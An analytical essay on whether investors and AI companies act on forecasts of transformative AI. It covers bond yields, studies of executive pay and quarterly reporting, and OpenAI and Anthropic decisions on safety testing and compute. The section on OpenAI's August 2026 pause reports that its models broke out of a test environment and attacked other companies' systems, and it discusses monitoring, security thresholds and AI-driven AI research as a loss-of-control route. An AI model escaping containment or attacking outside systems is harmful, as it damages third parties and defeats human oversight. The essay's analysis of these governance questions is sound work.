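Interest rates could be used to test whether investors believe forecasts of powerful AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers AI that either raises world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die, so either belief should reduce saving and raise real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the Ramsey rule, expecting faster growth raises g, and expecting extinction raises ρ. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 30% would imply a real rate of 31%.

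Some evidence supports the link between expected lifespan and saving. In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues report that people in Malawi saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. They also report that people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

The essay gives the rise in the 30-year real interest rate that their model predicts for different beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive.

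| Investors' belief | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% chance by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% chance by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% chance by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% chance by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% chance by 2027 | 13 |

At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6%. From this, Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave very little probability to transformative AI within ten years, unless the market was badly wrong.

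Bond investors are a useful group to study because rivalry and external costs give them little reason to ignore a forecast. Anyone who expects real rates to rise can bet against long-term bonds whatever other investors do, but the bet pays only if those investors change their minds before a catastrophe. Chow and colleagues suggest that people who believe the forecast could borrow and spend now instead, but few can borrow enough to move the price of US government debt.

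The more serious objections concern the link between AI and interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) points out that "economic growth" can mean different things. Chow and colleagues accept that rates need not rise with growth if AI creates new goods that people want to save for, or if people care mainly about how their consumption compares with others'. Greater uncertainty about future income could even lower rates, because cautious people would save more.

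Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has produced two models with opposite results for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that people's wealth when AI arrives will determine how much of its labour they control. They therefore race to invest beforehand, which could push interest rates as high as 16%. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to Blockworks, this happens because workers without access to riskier investments save desperately before AI replaces their wages. Maresca says that the two models "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities".

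Bond prices seem to respond to AI news in the opposite direction from the one the simple argument predicts. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls occurred mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

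Investors may have become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, such as AI shifting wealth towards rich households, which save more, or improving the government's finances and making its bonds safer. Their results suggest that investors take transformative AI seriously, but can't show whether investors expect prosperity or disaster.

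Over a longer period, real rates have risen. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds was about 2.95% on 24 September 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). That is 1.35 percentage points above the rate at the end of 2022. On 2 December the ten-year real yield was 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). If AI expectations explained the whole increase in the 30-year rate, the increase would fit slightly more than a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, but it would be far too small for an even chance within ten years.

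But real rates often move this much for other reasons. The 30-year rate rose by two percentage points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Heavy borrowing to build AI could also raise rates, even if lenders expect growth far below 30%. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that five companies' capital spending was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. In February 2026, nearly 60% of the economists in a University of Chicago poll expected AI to have a negligible effect on the neutral real interest rate, according to Robeco's *Divergent* (2026).

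Rates near 3% are therefore weak evidence about what investors believe. They count against a widespread belief in transformative AI within a few years only if that belief would reduce saving, and Maresca's later model shows that it might increase saving instead. Whatever its cause, the increase in rates lowers the weight of distant losses for anyone who discounts at the market rate. A $100 loss that is certain to occur in thirty years counts as $62 today at a rate of 1.6%, and as $42 at 2.95%.

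## What studies of other companies show about pay, reporting and long-run investment

Economists have studied how managers behave when their pay or reporting duties change. These studies are the best available evidence on the horizon effect, because a change such as a new accounting rule can let a chief executive sell her shares sooner without changing her competitors or her beliefs about the future.

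### Small sacrifices for this quarter's earnings

Many executives admit to short-termism. In late 2003, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2004). Of those surveyed, 78% said they would give up economic value to make their company's reported earnings smoother from one period to the next. In a later draft, they added that a majority would avoid starting a worthwhile project if it meant missing analysts' consensus forecast for the current quarter. *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that the researchers had expected finance chiefs to rely on accounting adjustments and were surprised to find them changing business decisions instead.

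Later writers sometimes merge the two results. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, write that 78% of the executives would sacrifice worthwhile projects to avoid missing quarterly expectations. But 78% is the share who would give up long-term value to smooth earnings, including those who would give up only a small amount.

The survey's main weakness is that it records what executives say they would do, so it can't show how often they do it or how much their companies lose. Some of the sacrifices may be sensible, since the executives expected a severe market reaction if they missed a target.

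### An accounting reform that let executives sell sooner

Until 2005, American companies could pay executives in share options with almost no effect on reported profits. An option gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a set price. If that price equalled the share price on the day of the grant, the company recorded no expense. A new accounting standard, FAS 123-R, then required companies to record the estimated value of the options as an expense.

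The standard also covered unvested options that companies had granted years earlier. Companies could avoid the expense by letting those options vest before the standard took effect, and 723 did so for their chief executives. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, used this episode to test whether chief executives invest less when they can sell sooner. The early vesting removed 78% of these chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options.

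Companies whose financial year ended between June and December had to comply first. They mostly brought vesting forward in 2005, while otherwise similar companies with earlier year-ends mostly did so in 2006. Ladika and Sautner found that each group tended to cut investment in the year it brought vesting forward. At the median company, combined spending on equipment, buildings and research fell by $14 million. The cuts were deeper at companies where the chief executive's horizon had shortened more.

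The chief executives gained from these cuts. Their companies soon reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often, and their share prices rose for a time. Over the following year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received.

This study comes close to isolating the horizon effect. The same people ran the same companies against the same competitors, and the main change was how soon they could sell their shares. Its main weakness is that boards chose whether to bring vesting forward, and boards that did may have differed from those that didn't. The staggered dates deal with much of this problem, because companies had set their year-ends long before. But early vesting also made it easier for chief executives to leave, and more of them left voluntarily. Some who cut investment may have been planning to leave. That would still be a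 horizon effect, but the result would then apply less well to executives who expect to stay.

Schymik, Meier and colleagues (2023), in *Capital (Mis)allocation, Incentives and Productivity*, studied another consequence of the same reform. It had made options more expensive to grant, so companies shifted pay towards cash bonuses, which depend on current profits. The researchers followed 725 listed American companies from 2000 to 2014, comparing the four-fifths whose chief executives held unexercised options in 2004 with the rest, which had less reason to change how they paid people.

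They also sorted investment by how quickly it loses value, from land, which loses none, to advertising, which loses 60% a year. Companies exposed to the reform shifted towards spending with a quick payoff. When one kind of investment lost value ten percentage points a year faster than another, as computers do compared with research, exposed companies spent 5–10% more on it relative to other companies. Their productivity fell, and the return they required on new projects rose by 0.4 percentage points (the sample average was 14.6%).

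In the researchers' model, a bonus based on this year's profits makes a rational manager act as if she had present bias. The reform reduces the weight she gives to all later results by about 3% and lowers real wages across the economy by 0.2% in the long run. These effects are modest. Raising the required return by 0.4 percentage points reduces the weight of a gain ten years away by only about 3%, although a required return of 14.6% already removes three-quarters of that gain's weight.

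This study has a less reliable comparison group. Companies that paid in options before 2005 may have been more exposed to the growth of computing and online advertising, both of which count as short-lived investment. The researchers compared different kinds of spending within the same company and year, so a general fall in a company's investment could not produce their result, but a shift towards computing and advertising could. The two studies also do not fully confirm each other, because anything else unusual about American companies around 2005 could have affected both.

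### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

Even a company with patient managers can neglect slow projects, because the law may stop it from collecting the later rewards. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied this problem in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, using American data on cancer trials. To sell a new cancer drug, a company usually has to show that it helps patients live longer. The company can show this quickly if most patients would otherwise die within months. Trials take much longer for drugs that treat early-stage cancer, and longer still for drugs that prevent cancer.

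Patents last 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before trials begin. Long trials therefore delay profits and leave fewer years of sales under patent. Suppose two drugs would each earn $100 million a year under patent, but one needs five years of trials and the other fifteen. Ignoring patent extensions, the first earns $1.5 billion and the second $500 million, so even a company that did not discount future profits would prefer the first.

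If the patent instead ran for fifteen years from the day of approval, both drugs would earn $1.5 billion, and the perfectly patient company would value them equally. A company that discounted at 10% a year would value the slower drug at only 39% as much as the faster one, because its profits would start ten years later. The researchers' theory therefore treats impatience and short patent life as separate problems. A longer patent fixes short patent life but does much less about impatience, since an impatient company gives little weight to extra sales in the distant future.

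Their data show that companies run fewer trials for cancers that patients survive for longer. Research on blood cancers was not skewed in this way. For those cancers, regulators often accept an earlier sign that a drug works, such as a change in blood cells, so trials can be short even when patients live for years. This suggests that the gap in research is due at least partly to the length of trials, and not only to early-stage cancer being harder to treat or its patients having less need of new drugs. The researchers estimated that American patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits.

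That total is a rough extrapolation, and the data don't separate the two causes as well as the theory does. An early sign of success brings profits forward and also leaves more time on the patent, so the blood cancer result shows that delay matters but not how much of the neglect comes from impatience. Similarly, an outsider who sees only that an AI company has neglected a project could easily blame a short planning horizon when the cause is a rule about who profits.

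### Whether better long-range forecasts could change investment

If investors can't see the benefits of a long project, a manager who cares about today's share price has little reason to start it. In *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2022) argue that better forecasts can reduce this problem, provided they cover the same period as the project.

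As a simplified example, suppose a project costs $7 million and will add $10 million to the company's value in five years, and its manager cares equally about today's share price and the company's eventual value. Investors can't observe the project directly, and their five-year forecasts include only a fifth of the gain, so the company's market value rises by $2 million. The manager averages $2 million and $10 million, values the project at $6 million and rejects it. If the forecasts included three-fifths of the gain, she would value the project at $8 million and go ahead. Better forecasts of next year's earnings would raise the share-price reward for a competing project that pays off next year, but would not help this one.

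To test the theory, Dessaint and colleagues estimated how far ahead companies plan by searching regulatory filings for phrases such as "5-year strategic plan". They found planning periods for 3,925 companies. These periods averaged about four and a half years across industries, ranged from one to eight, and were longest in industries such as shipbuilding, mining and electricity supply. The researchers then measured, for each year, how well analysts' forecasts predicted actual earnings one to two years ahead and further out.

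Companies in industries with long projects invested relatively more when long-range forecasts improved, and those in industries with short projects invested relatively more when short-range forecasts improved. The pattern was stronger where managers had more reason to care about the current share price, such as when their pay depended on it or they feared a takeover. Companies operating in several industries moved money between their divisions in the same way. Investors also responded more favourably to purchases of businesses with long projects when long-range forecasts were better.

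The study measures forecast quality as a yearly average for the whole economy, so anything else that changed in the same years and affected long projects more than short ones could produce the main result. Comparing divisions of the same company makes this less likely, because it removes the effect of anything that affected the company as a whole that year, but it does not rule out a change that favoured one industry over another.

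These findings are the best reason to think that better long-range AI forecasts could change investment even if executives' pay stayed the same. But the forecasts would have to affect the share price, so investors would also need to know whether the company was doing anything to prevent an accident. A forecast for 2050 is also far beyond the planning periods in the study.

In earlier work, the same researchers found that analysts' short-range forecasts have become more informative since the early 1980s, while their long-range forecasts have become less so. An AI company could face an extreme version of this imbalance if investors get precise forecasts of next quarter's subscriptions and vague ones of accidents five years away. One remedy would be to tell investors more about its spending. Dessaint and colleagues' main result tends to disappear among companies that disclose their investment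 plans, presumably because investors can judge those plans directly.

### The damage missing from the economy

Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that the stock market's short-termism seriously harms the economy. If it did, he argues in *Missing the Target* (2022), American companies would be spending less on research as a share of the economy, but they are spending more. Investment in equipment would have weakened more in the United States than in countries where the stock market has less influence, but it has weakened in those countries too. Companies would be running out of cash after paying so much to shareholders, but they have held plenty. Investors would refuse to pay for distant profits, but they have put very high values on technology companies years before most of the profits they hoped for.

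A commentary in Fortune (2025) makes a similar point about Amazon, Google and Meta, which report quarterly but still spend billions of dollars a year on speculative projects. The recent boom in spending on AI computing strengthens this argument, at least for companies in fashionable industries.

Roe also argues that the economy can make up for one company's mistake. If a listed manufacturer drops a good project to protect this quarter's earnings, a private company or a start-up may take it up. Schymik and colleagues cite research by Asker and others suggesting that private companies invest substantially more than listed ones and respond more to new opportunities.

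However, national totals can't show what companies would have spent if their managers had been more patient. Research could have risen from 2% of the economy to 3% when more patient managers would have raised it to 4%. Companies can also shift from durable to short-lived investment, or from research on preventing cancer to research on treating its last stages, without changing the total much. The 0.2% fall in wages that Schymik and colleagues estimate would be almost impossible to detect in national statistics. Roe's evidence therefore counts strongly against claims that short-termism has badly damaged the economy, but only weakly against the smaller effects found in the studies of pay.

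The evidence suggests that investors are slow to punish companies that cut useful research to improve their earnings. This weakens his argument, because managers can gain from the cuts before the punishment comes. *Making Sense of Cents* (Bhojraj and colleagues, 2009) compared companies that used such cuts and accounting adjustments to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts with companies that did neither and narrowly missed. The first group's shares did better initially but worse over three years. The chief executives Ladika and Sautner studied likewise sold many of their shares while prices were still up.

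Not every spending cut is a mistake. Gunny (2010) found that companies that cut spending to just reach an earnings target later performed better than companies that missed the target without making such cuts. Managers who expect good results may be the most anxious to avoid a miss that would wrongly suggest the company is doing badly. Some of the projects they cut may also have been poor.

### Paying executives for later results

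If short vesting periods encourage managers to cut investment, longer ones should encourage them to invest. Flammer and Bansal tested this idea using votes on shareholder proposals at American companies to give executives more long-term pay, such as restricted shares, which they can't sell straight away. Companies where a proposal passes may differ in many ways from those where it fails, so they compared companies where the vote was close. A company where the proposal wins 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it wins 49.9%, because chance largely determines which of the two adopts the policy.

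On the day of the vote, the shares of companies that narrowly passed a proposal returned 1.14% more than those of companies that narrowly rejected one. At the companies that passed one, profitability and sales growth fell slightly in the first year and rose later, with higher operating profits appearing after two years. These companies also spent more on research and obtained more patents, including more that proved either very influential or worthless. Managers seem to have taken on projects that lowered profits at first and were more likely to fail.

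This design gives good evidence that the votes caused the changes, but only for companies that activist shareholders had already targeted. Flammer and Bansal think these companies resemble others with activist shareholders, a group that includes nearly all large listed American companies but not necessarily smaller ones. Investors probably target companies where they expect long-term pay to help, so the same policy might do less elsewhere. Long-term pay can also take several forms, and the votes don't show which works best.

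The result supports one part of the case for delaying AI executives' rewards, which is that later pay can change what managers do while their competitors carry on as before. But long-term pay also encouraged riskier research, and in an AI company the research itself may be dangerous. An executive whose shares vest in 2032 might spend more on making models safe, on making them capable, or on both.

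### Reporting twice a year

Companies could also reduce short-term pressure by reporting their results less often. On 5 May 2026, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, proposed letting them file reports every six months instead of every quarter. According to Fenwick's *SEC Proposal Would Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S* (2026), companies would choose once a year and could not switch partway through the year. Any that failed to choose would stay on quarterly reports. A newly listed AI company such as Anthropic would have the same choice as listed companies in other industries.

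The SEC required American companies to report twice a year from 1955 until 1970, when it replaced the half-yearly reports with more detailed quarterly ones. *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), the SEC document that sets out the proposal, recounts this history and reviews research on what happened when reporting became more frequent in various places.

| Where | Change | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
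| United States, 1950–1970 | From yearly to half-yearly to quarterly reports | A large fall in investment |
| United States, around the same period | More frequent reports | Fewer innovations |
| European Union | From half-yearly to quarterly reports | More overproduction and more cuts to optional spending, which can raise short-term profits |
| United Kingdom | Compulsory quarterly reports from 2007 | No significant change in investment |
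| Singapore | Changes in reporting frequency | Little effect on investment |

The early American results give the strongest support for the proposal, but they date from before computer trading, when large funds owned far fewer shares. A fall in investment can also be a good sign. The SEC cites theoretical work in which frequent reports discourage managers from starting unprofitable projects, and evidence that such reports help shareholders stop managers from misusing the company's resources.

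The British government made quarterly reports compulsory in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. About 91% of companies were still reporting quarterly at the end of 2015, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. By 2017, about 40% of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London market, had moved to half-yearly reports, and Goldman Sachs found no effect on how investors valued them. AFREF, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, cites a study of the British changes in which researchers called a return to half-yearly reports "not an effective remedy" for short-termism.

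However, the lack of an effect in Britain is weak evidence that American quarterly reports do no harm. American reports contain full accounts, while British quarterly statements had to give only a general description of a company's position and of any important events. Many British companies gave no sales or earnings figures, and managers who don't have to publish a quarter's earnings have little reason to distort them to please investors.

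The SEC itself thinks less frequent reports are unlikely to affect investments meant to earn profits in five or ten years, and that the design of executives' pay and companies' own earnings forecasts may matter more. Most of the quarterly pressure could also remain, because the proposal would let companies keep issuing quarterly earnings releases. Larger American companies already issue a separate release with more than nine in ten of their quarterly reports.

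Supporters and opponents of less frequent reporting disagree mainly over whether a small possible gain is worth the loss of information. FCLTGlobal (2026), an organisation that promotes long-term investing, argues that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors. The Cato Institute puts more weight on cost, citing an SEC estimate that a company would save about $198,000 a year. That saving would be trivial for a company that trains advanced AI models.

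The SEC acknowledges, however, that longer gaps between reports give an advantage to investors who can afford other sources of information, such as satellite images of shops. Companies may then have to offer higher returns to attract other investors. CFA Institute (2026), a professional body for investment analysts, found that 85% of the investors it surveyed considered managers' incentives and pay significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting. These investors use quarterly reports and have an interest in keeping them, but their view of pay is consistent with the research on vesting and shareholder votes.

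Specialists are also divided. A group of accounting researchers supports making half-yearly reports optional rather than compulsory (*Comment Letter on the SEC's Proposal to Replace Quarterly Reporting*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). CCMR (2026), which researches financial regulation, reviewed the literature and found the benefits of less frequent reporting unclear. It argues that short-termism, where it exists, probably comes from several market forces that less frequent reporting may not address.

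The public response was less divided. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reported a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach, who found that 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters received by 8 August opposed the proposal. In *US regulators want to make corporate earnings reports less frequent* (2026), Zach considers this the most opposition any proposed federal rule has met. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, attributed the letters to "a misunderstanding", according to Keep It Quarterly's *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026), a campaign page that urges readers to write again. The letters show opposition among the people who wrote them, but they don't show how the proposal would affect investment.

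The SEC's rule on semi-annual reporting was still a proposal on 24 November 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton published *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026). In it, four professors object that the SEC overstates the rule's benefits and understates its harm. Even if the SEC adopts the rule, it would probably affect the safety decisions of an AI company's managers much less than a change in when they can sell their shares.

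### Lost profits and harm to outsiders

Almost all of these studies measure losses to the company and its shareholders, such as lower investment, productivity or share value. Even the cancer study, which counts lost years of life, concerns drugs that companies failed to develop rather than injuries they caused. These studies therefore can't show whether longer horizons would make an AI company more careful about damage it doesn't have to pay for. Roe thinks people often blame short-termism when a company damages the environment, although the company may do so simply because the harm falls on others.

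Flammer and Bansal found that after shareholders narrowly approved long-term pay, companies scored higher on an index of social performance, especially for their treatment of employees and the environment. Longer horizons may therefore help outsiders somewhat, most plausibly where a good reputation or loyal staff eventually benefits the company. But the index rates companies' conduct, so it doesn't measure how much harm they avoided.

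## What AI companies' own decisions show

The studies of other companies mostly measured losses to the companies themselves, so how AI companies treat dangers to the public has to be judged from their decisions, without the comparison groups a study would provide. Journalists and the companies have described four decisions, three about safety and one about computing power, in enough detail to compare with the three views. All four come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the safety decisions attracted attention partly because something had gone wrong, so they may make the industry look less careful than it usually is.

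### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. It acted on a long-range forecast that superintelligence might arrive before 2030.

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after ten months, and said it was moving the team's work into its wider research. Both of the team's leaders left that month. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, Fortune reported that the team never got the computing power it was promised.

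OpenAI's promise covered a fixed amount of computing power, so it should have become easier to keep as the company's capacity grew. That capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At that pace, 20% of the 2023 amount equals less than 7% of the 2024 amount and about 2% of the 2025 amount. These shares would be higher if OpenAI had included capacity that its suppliers had yet to deliver. The promise was hardest to keep in the first year, when chips for the team would have taken a noticeable share away from products.

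OpenAI had made the forecast itself, so disbelief is an unlikely explanation, although the managers who allocated the chips may not have believed the forecast. Rivalry made the chips more valuable for products. But while a pause by one company may achieve little if competitors carry on, alignment research would still be useful, because its results could help whoever builds superintelligence first. Short planning horizons therefore fit this case best, since the benefits of the research were years away and those of the products were immediate. A personal conflict may also have contributed, as the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, had joined the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

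Several groups took over parts of the work. In May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board. A separate Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lost two leaders in less than a year. By April 2025, OpenAI had divided that team's work among several others and put safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group, whose leader serves for one year. OpenAI told Obsolete that this rotation balances continuity with fresh perspectives. It also means that nobody leads the group long enough to be held accountable for a risk five years away.

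In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved another group, its Mission Alignment team, and later made its safety staff report to the head of research, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

### Days instead of months for safety tests

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gives testers to check its models for dangers from months to days, citing eight people familiar with the matter. OpenAI was about to release its o3 model and faced new competition from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and suggested that it was unfair to describe testing as reduced.

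A company can spend fewer days on testing without running fewer tests, because software can run thousands of them at once. But some dangers appear only after skilled people have spent weeks trying to provoke them, and computers can't shorten that work much.

The relevant warnings were about near-term risks. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had each found that their best models were close to giving non-experts meaningful help in making biological weapons. If a new model provided such help, someone could misuse it within months, while the managers who had approved its release were still in their jobs, so even a one-year planning horizon would include that danger.

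Competition between companies is a better explanation. According to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the week after the Financial Times report, so that it could adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The new version also allowed the release of "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, whereas the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which have had extra training for a particular purpose.

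Google, like OpenAI, was in a hurry. By mid-April 2025, it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model at the time, but had not published a safety report on it.

In 2026, the leading companies released their most powerful models more gradually. Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, in June. An Anthropic manager said at the launch that the company was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI announced on 7 August that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, and did not release it until September. It also decided to restrict the model's advanced cybersecurity features, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026). At least three weeks passed between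 OpenAI's warning and the release, but the dates don't show how many days testers had with the finished model, or whether the practice that the Financial Times described has ended.

### What OpenAI paused in August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then stopped several kinds of work at different times. One was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

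| When | What OpenAI stopped | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the July incident | Running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Signs that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity |
| Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Time to secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
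| Still on hold on 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Need for more evidence that the model would behave as intended |

杨, in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, writes that OpenAI's executives did not estimate how long the delays would last. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

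The incident prompted the first stoppage, but the restrictions on Astra had another cause, since Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI's framework committed it to pausing development if a model reached the Critical level. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, according to *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) from the Chinese news agency 财联社. Axios reports in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. A concern from 2023 therefore influenced a decision in 2026, because OpenAI had turned it into a rule that a test result could trigger.

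OpenAI's leaders also cited forecasts as reasons for the slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said he expected AI abilities to improve much faster than before, which made stronger safeguards more important. Altman attributed the slowdown to an accumulation of research findings and denied that any single event was decisive. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the July incident, though it agreed that the incident had made them more urgent. A company preparing to sell shares would prefer to present a pause as foresight, but OpenAI's own account lists the incident first among the developments that added urgency.

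Pachocki also admitted that OpenAI already had tools that could have detected what the models were trying to do, but had not used them on that evaluation because it had underestimated the system. By his account, the failure came from a wrong belief about what AI could already do, not from impatience.

The sceptical view fits this case best, in the sense that OpenAI acted mainly on what it had observed and measured. Short horizons could also explain it, because the danger became more immediate at the same time as it became better established. Rivalry fits worst, because OpenAI slowed down while both it and Anthropic were preparing to list their shares. Only days before OpenAI disclosed the pause, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

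The pause also had immediate benefits for OpenAI. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told Axios that more researchers would have followed without the pause. Experts estimated that the computing power for investigating the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, at most 0.03% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, but the lasting costs are larger. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors, and that the security work caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

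### Computing contracts that run to 2045

AI companies act on long-range forecasts whenever they order computing power, because data centres take years to build. In October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing, which showed how much it had committed to spend on computing power. Early estimates of the total differed mainly because some excluded leases. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives at least $475 billion for cloud computing and as much as $750 billion with leased chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the total at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the total after an amendment on 10 November as $900.9 billion, about half of which falls due between 2031 and 2045.

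Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or $68 billion a year at that rate. The commitments equal about 13 years of that revenue, and the $70.7 billion due in the first 12 months is slightly more than one year of it. The company can pay its suppliers and staff only if it keeps growing or raises more money, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

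Dario Amodei explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 how Anthropic decides how much computing power to order. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion a year in January. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion by December 2026 and $1 trillion by December 2027, and Anthropic could order computing power to match. But if it placed that order and revenue grew only fivefold a year, to $250 billion, the company would go bankrupt. Even revenue of $800 billion would not prevent that. If Anthropic ordered too little, customers would go to competitors.

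Small errors in such forecasts grow quickly. Revenue that rises 10% a month is about 10 times as large after two years, but at 15% a month it is about 29 times as large. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the range of outcomes becomes "really, really wide" one to two years ahead, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026).

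Anthropic still uses forecasts in its planning despite this uncertainty. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile, which is slower than in about nine-tenths of the outcomes it considers possible. A company could plan its safety work the same way. Lifland's 80% range for when AI will be able to replace a company's software engineers began in June 2027, which leaves roughly a 10% chance of an earlier date. A safety team using this method would try to have its safeguards ready by June 2027 rather than wait for his median date.

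OpenAI plans on a similar scale. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to rise from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to somewhat more than 10 in 2027. OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't really understand the risks*. Amodei said some competitors had apparently not "written down the spreadsheet", so some orders may not be based on careful forecasts.

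These purchases show that AI companies can plan far beyond the next quarter. External costs explain the contrast with safety better than short horizons do, because a company that orders too much computing power bears the loss itself, while much of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on others. Sceptics can reasonably reply that companies can check a demand forecast against sales every month and soon find their mistakes, whereas a bad forecast of catastrophe can go uncorrected for decades.

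A long-range commitment can also increase short-term pressure. Anthropic's payments over those first 12 months average about $1.4 billion a week, and it owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computing power. The contracts therefore make it harder for Anthropic to afford a delay that costs it sales. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

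Anthropic also wrote about another forecast in the same document. According to Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, the company's central business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. He adds that the company mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly there. Many safety researchers consider this plan the most likely route to a loss of control. Doubt about AI progress can't explain how a company with such a plan treats the danger.

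### Why incidents get a faster response than forecasts

| Decision | Forecast or warning available | Company's explanation | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises 20% of its computing power in 2023 and disbands the team in 2024 | Superintelligence might arrive before 2030 | It was moving the work into its wider research | Short horizons |
| OpenAI cuts testing from months to days, by April 2025 | Models were close to helping non-experts make biological weapons | Its testing was still rigorous | Rivalry |
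| OpenAI pauses some work in August 2026 | The July incident and Astra's test results | Safeguards had to keep up with abilities | Scepticism about long-range forecasts |
| Anthropic commits about $900 billion to computing | Demand would keep growing fast | It must order capacity years ahead | Costs borne by others |

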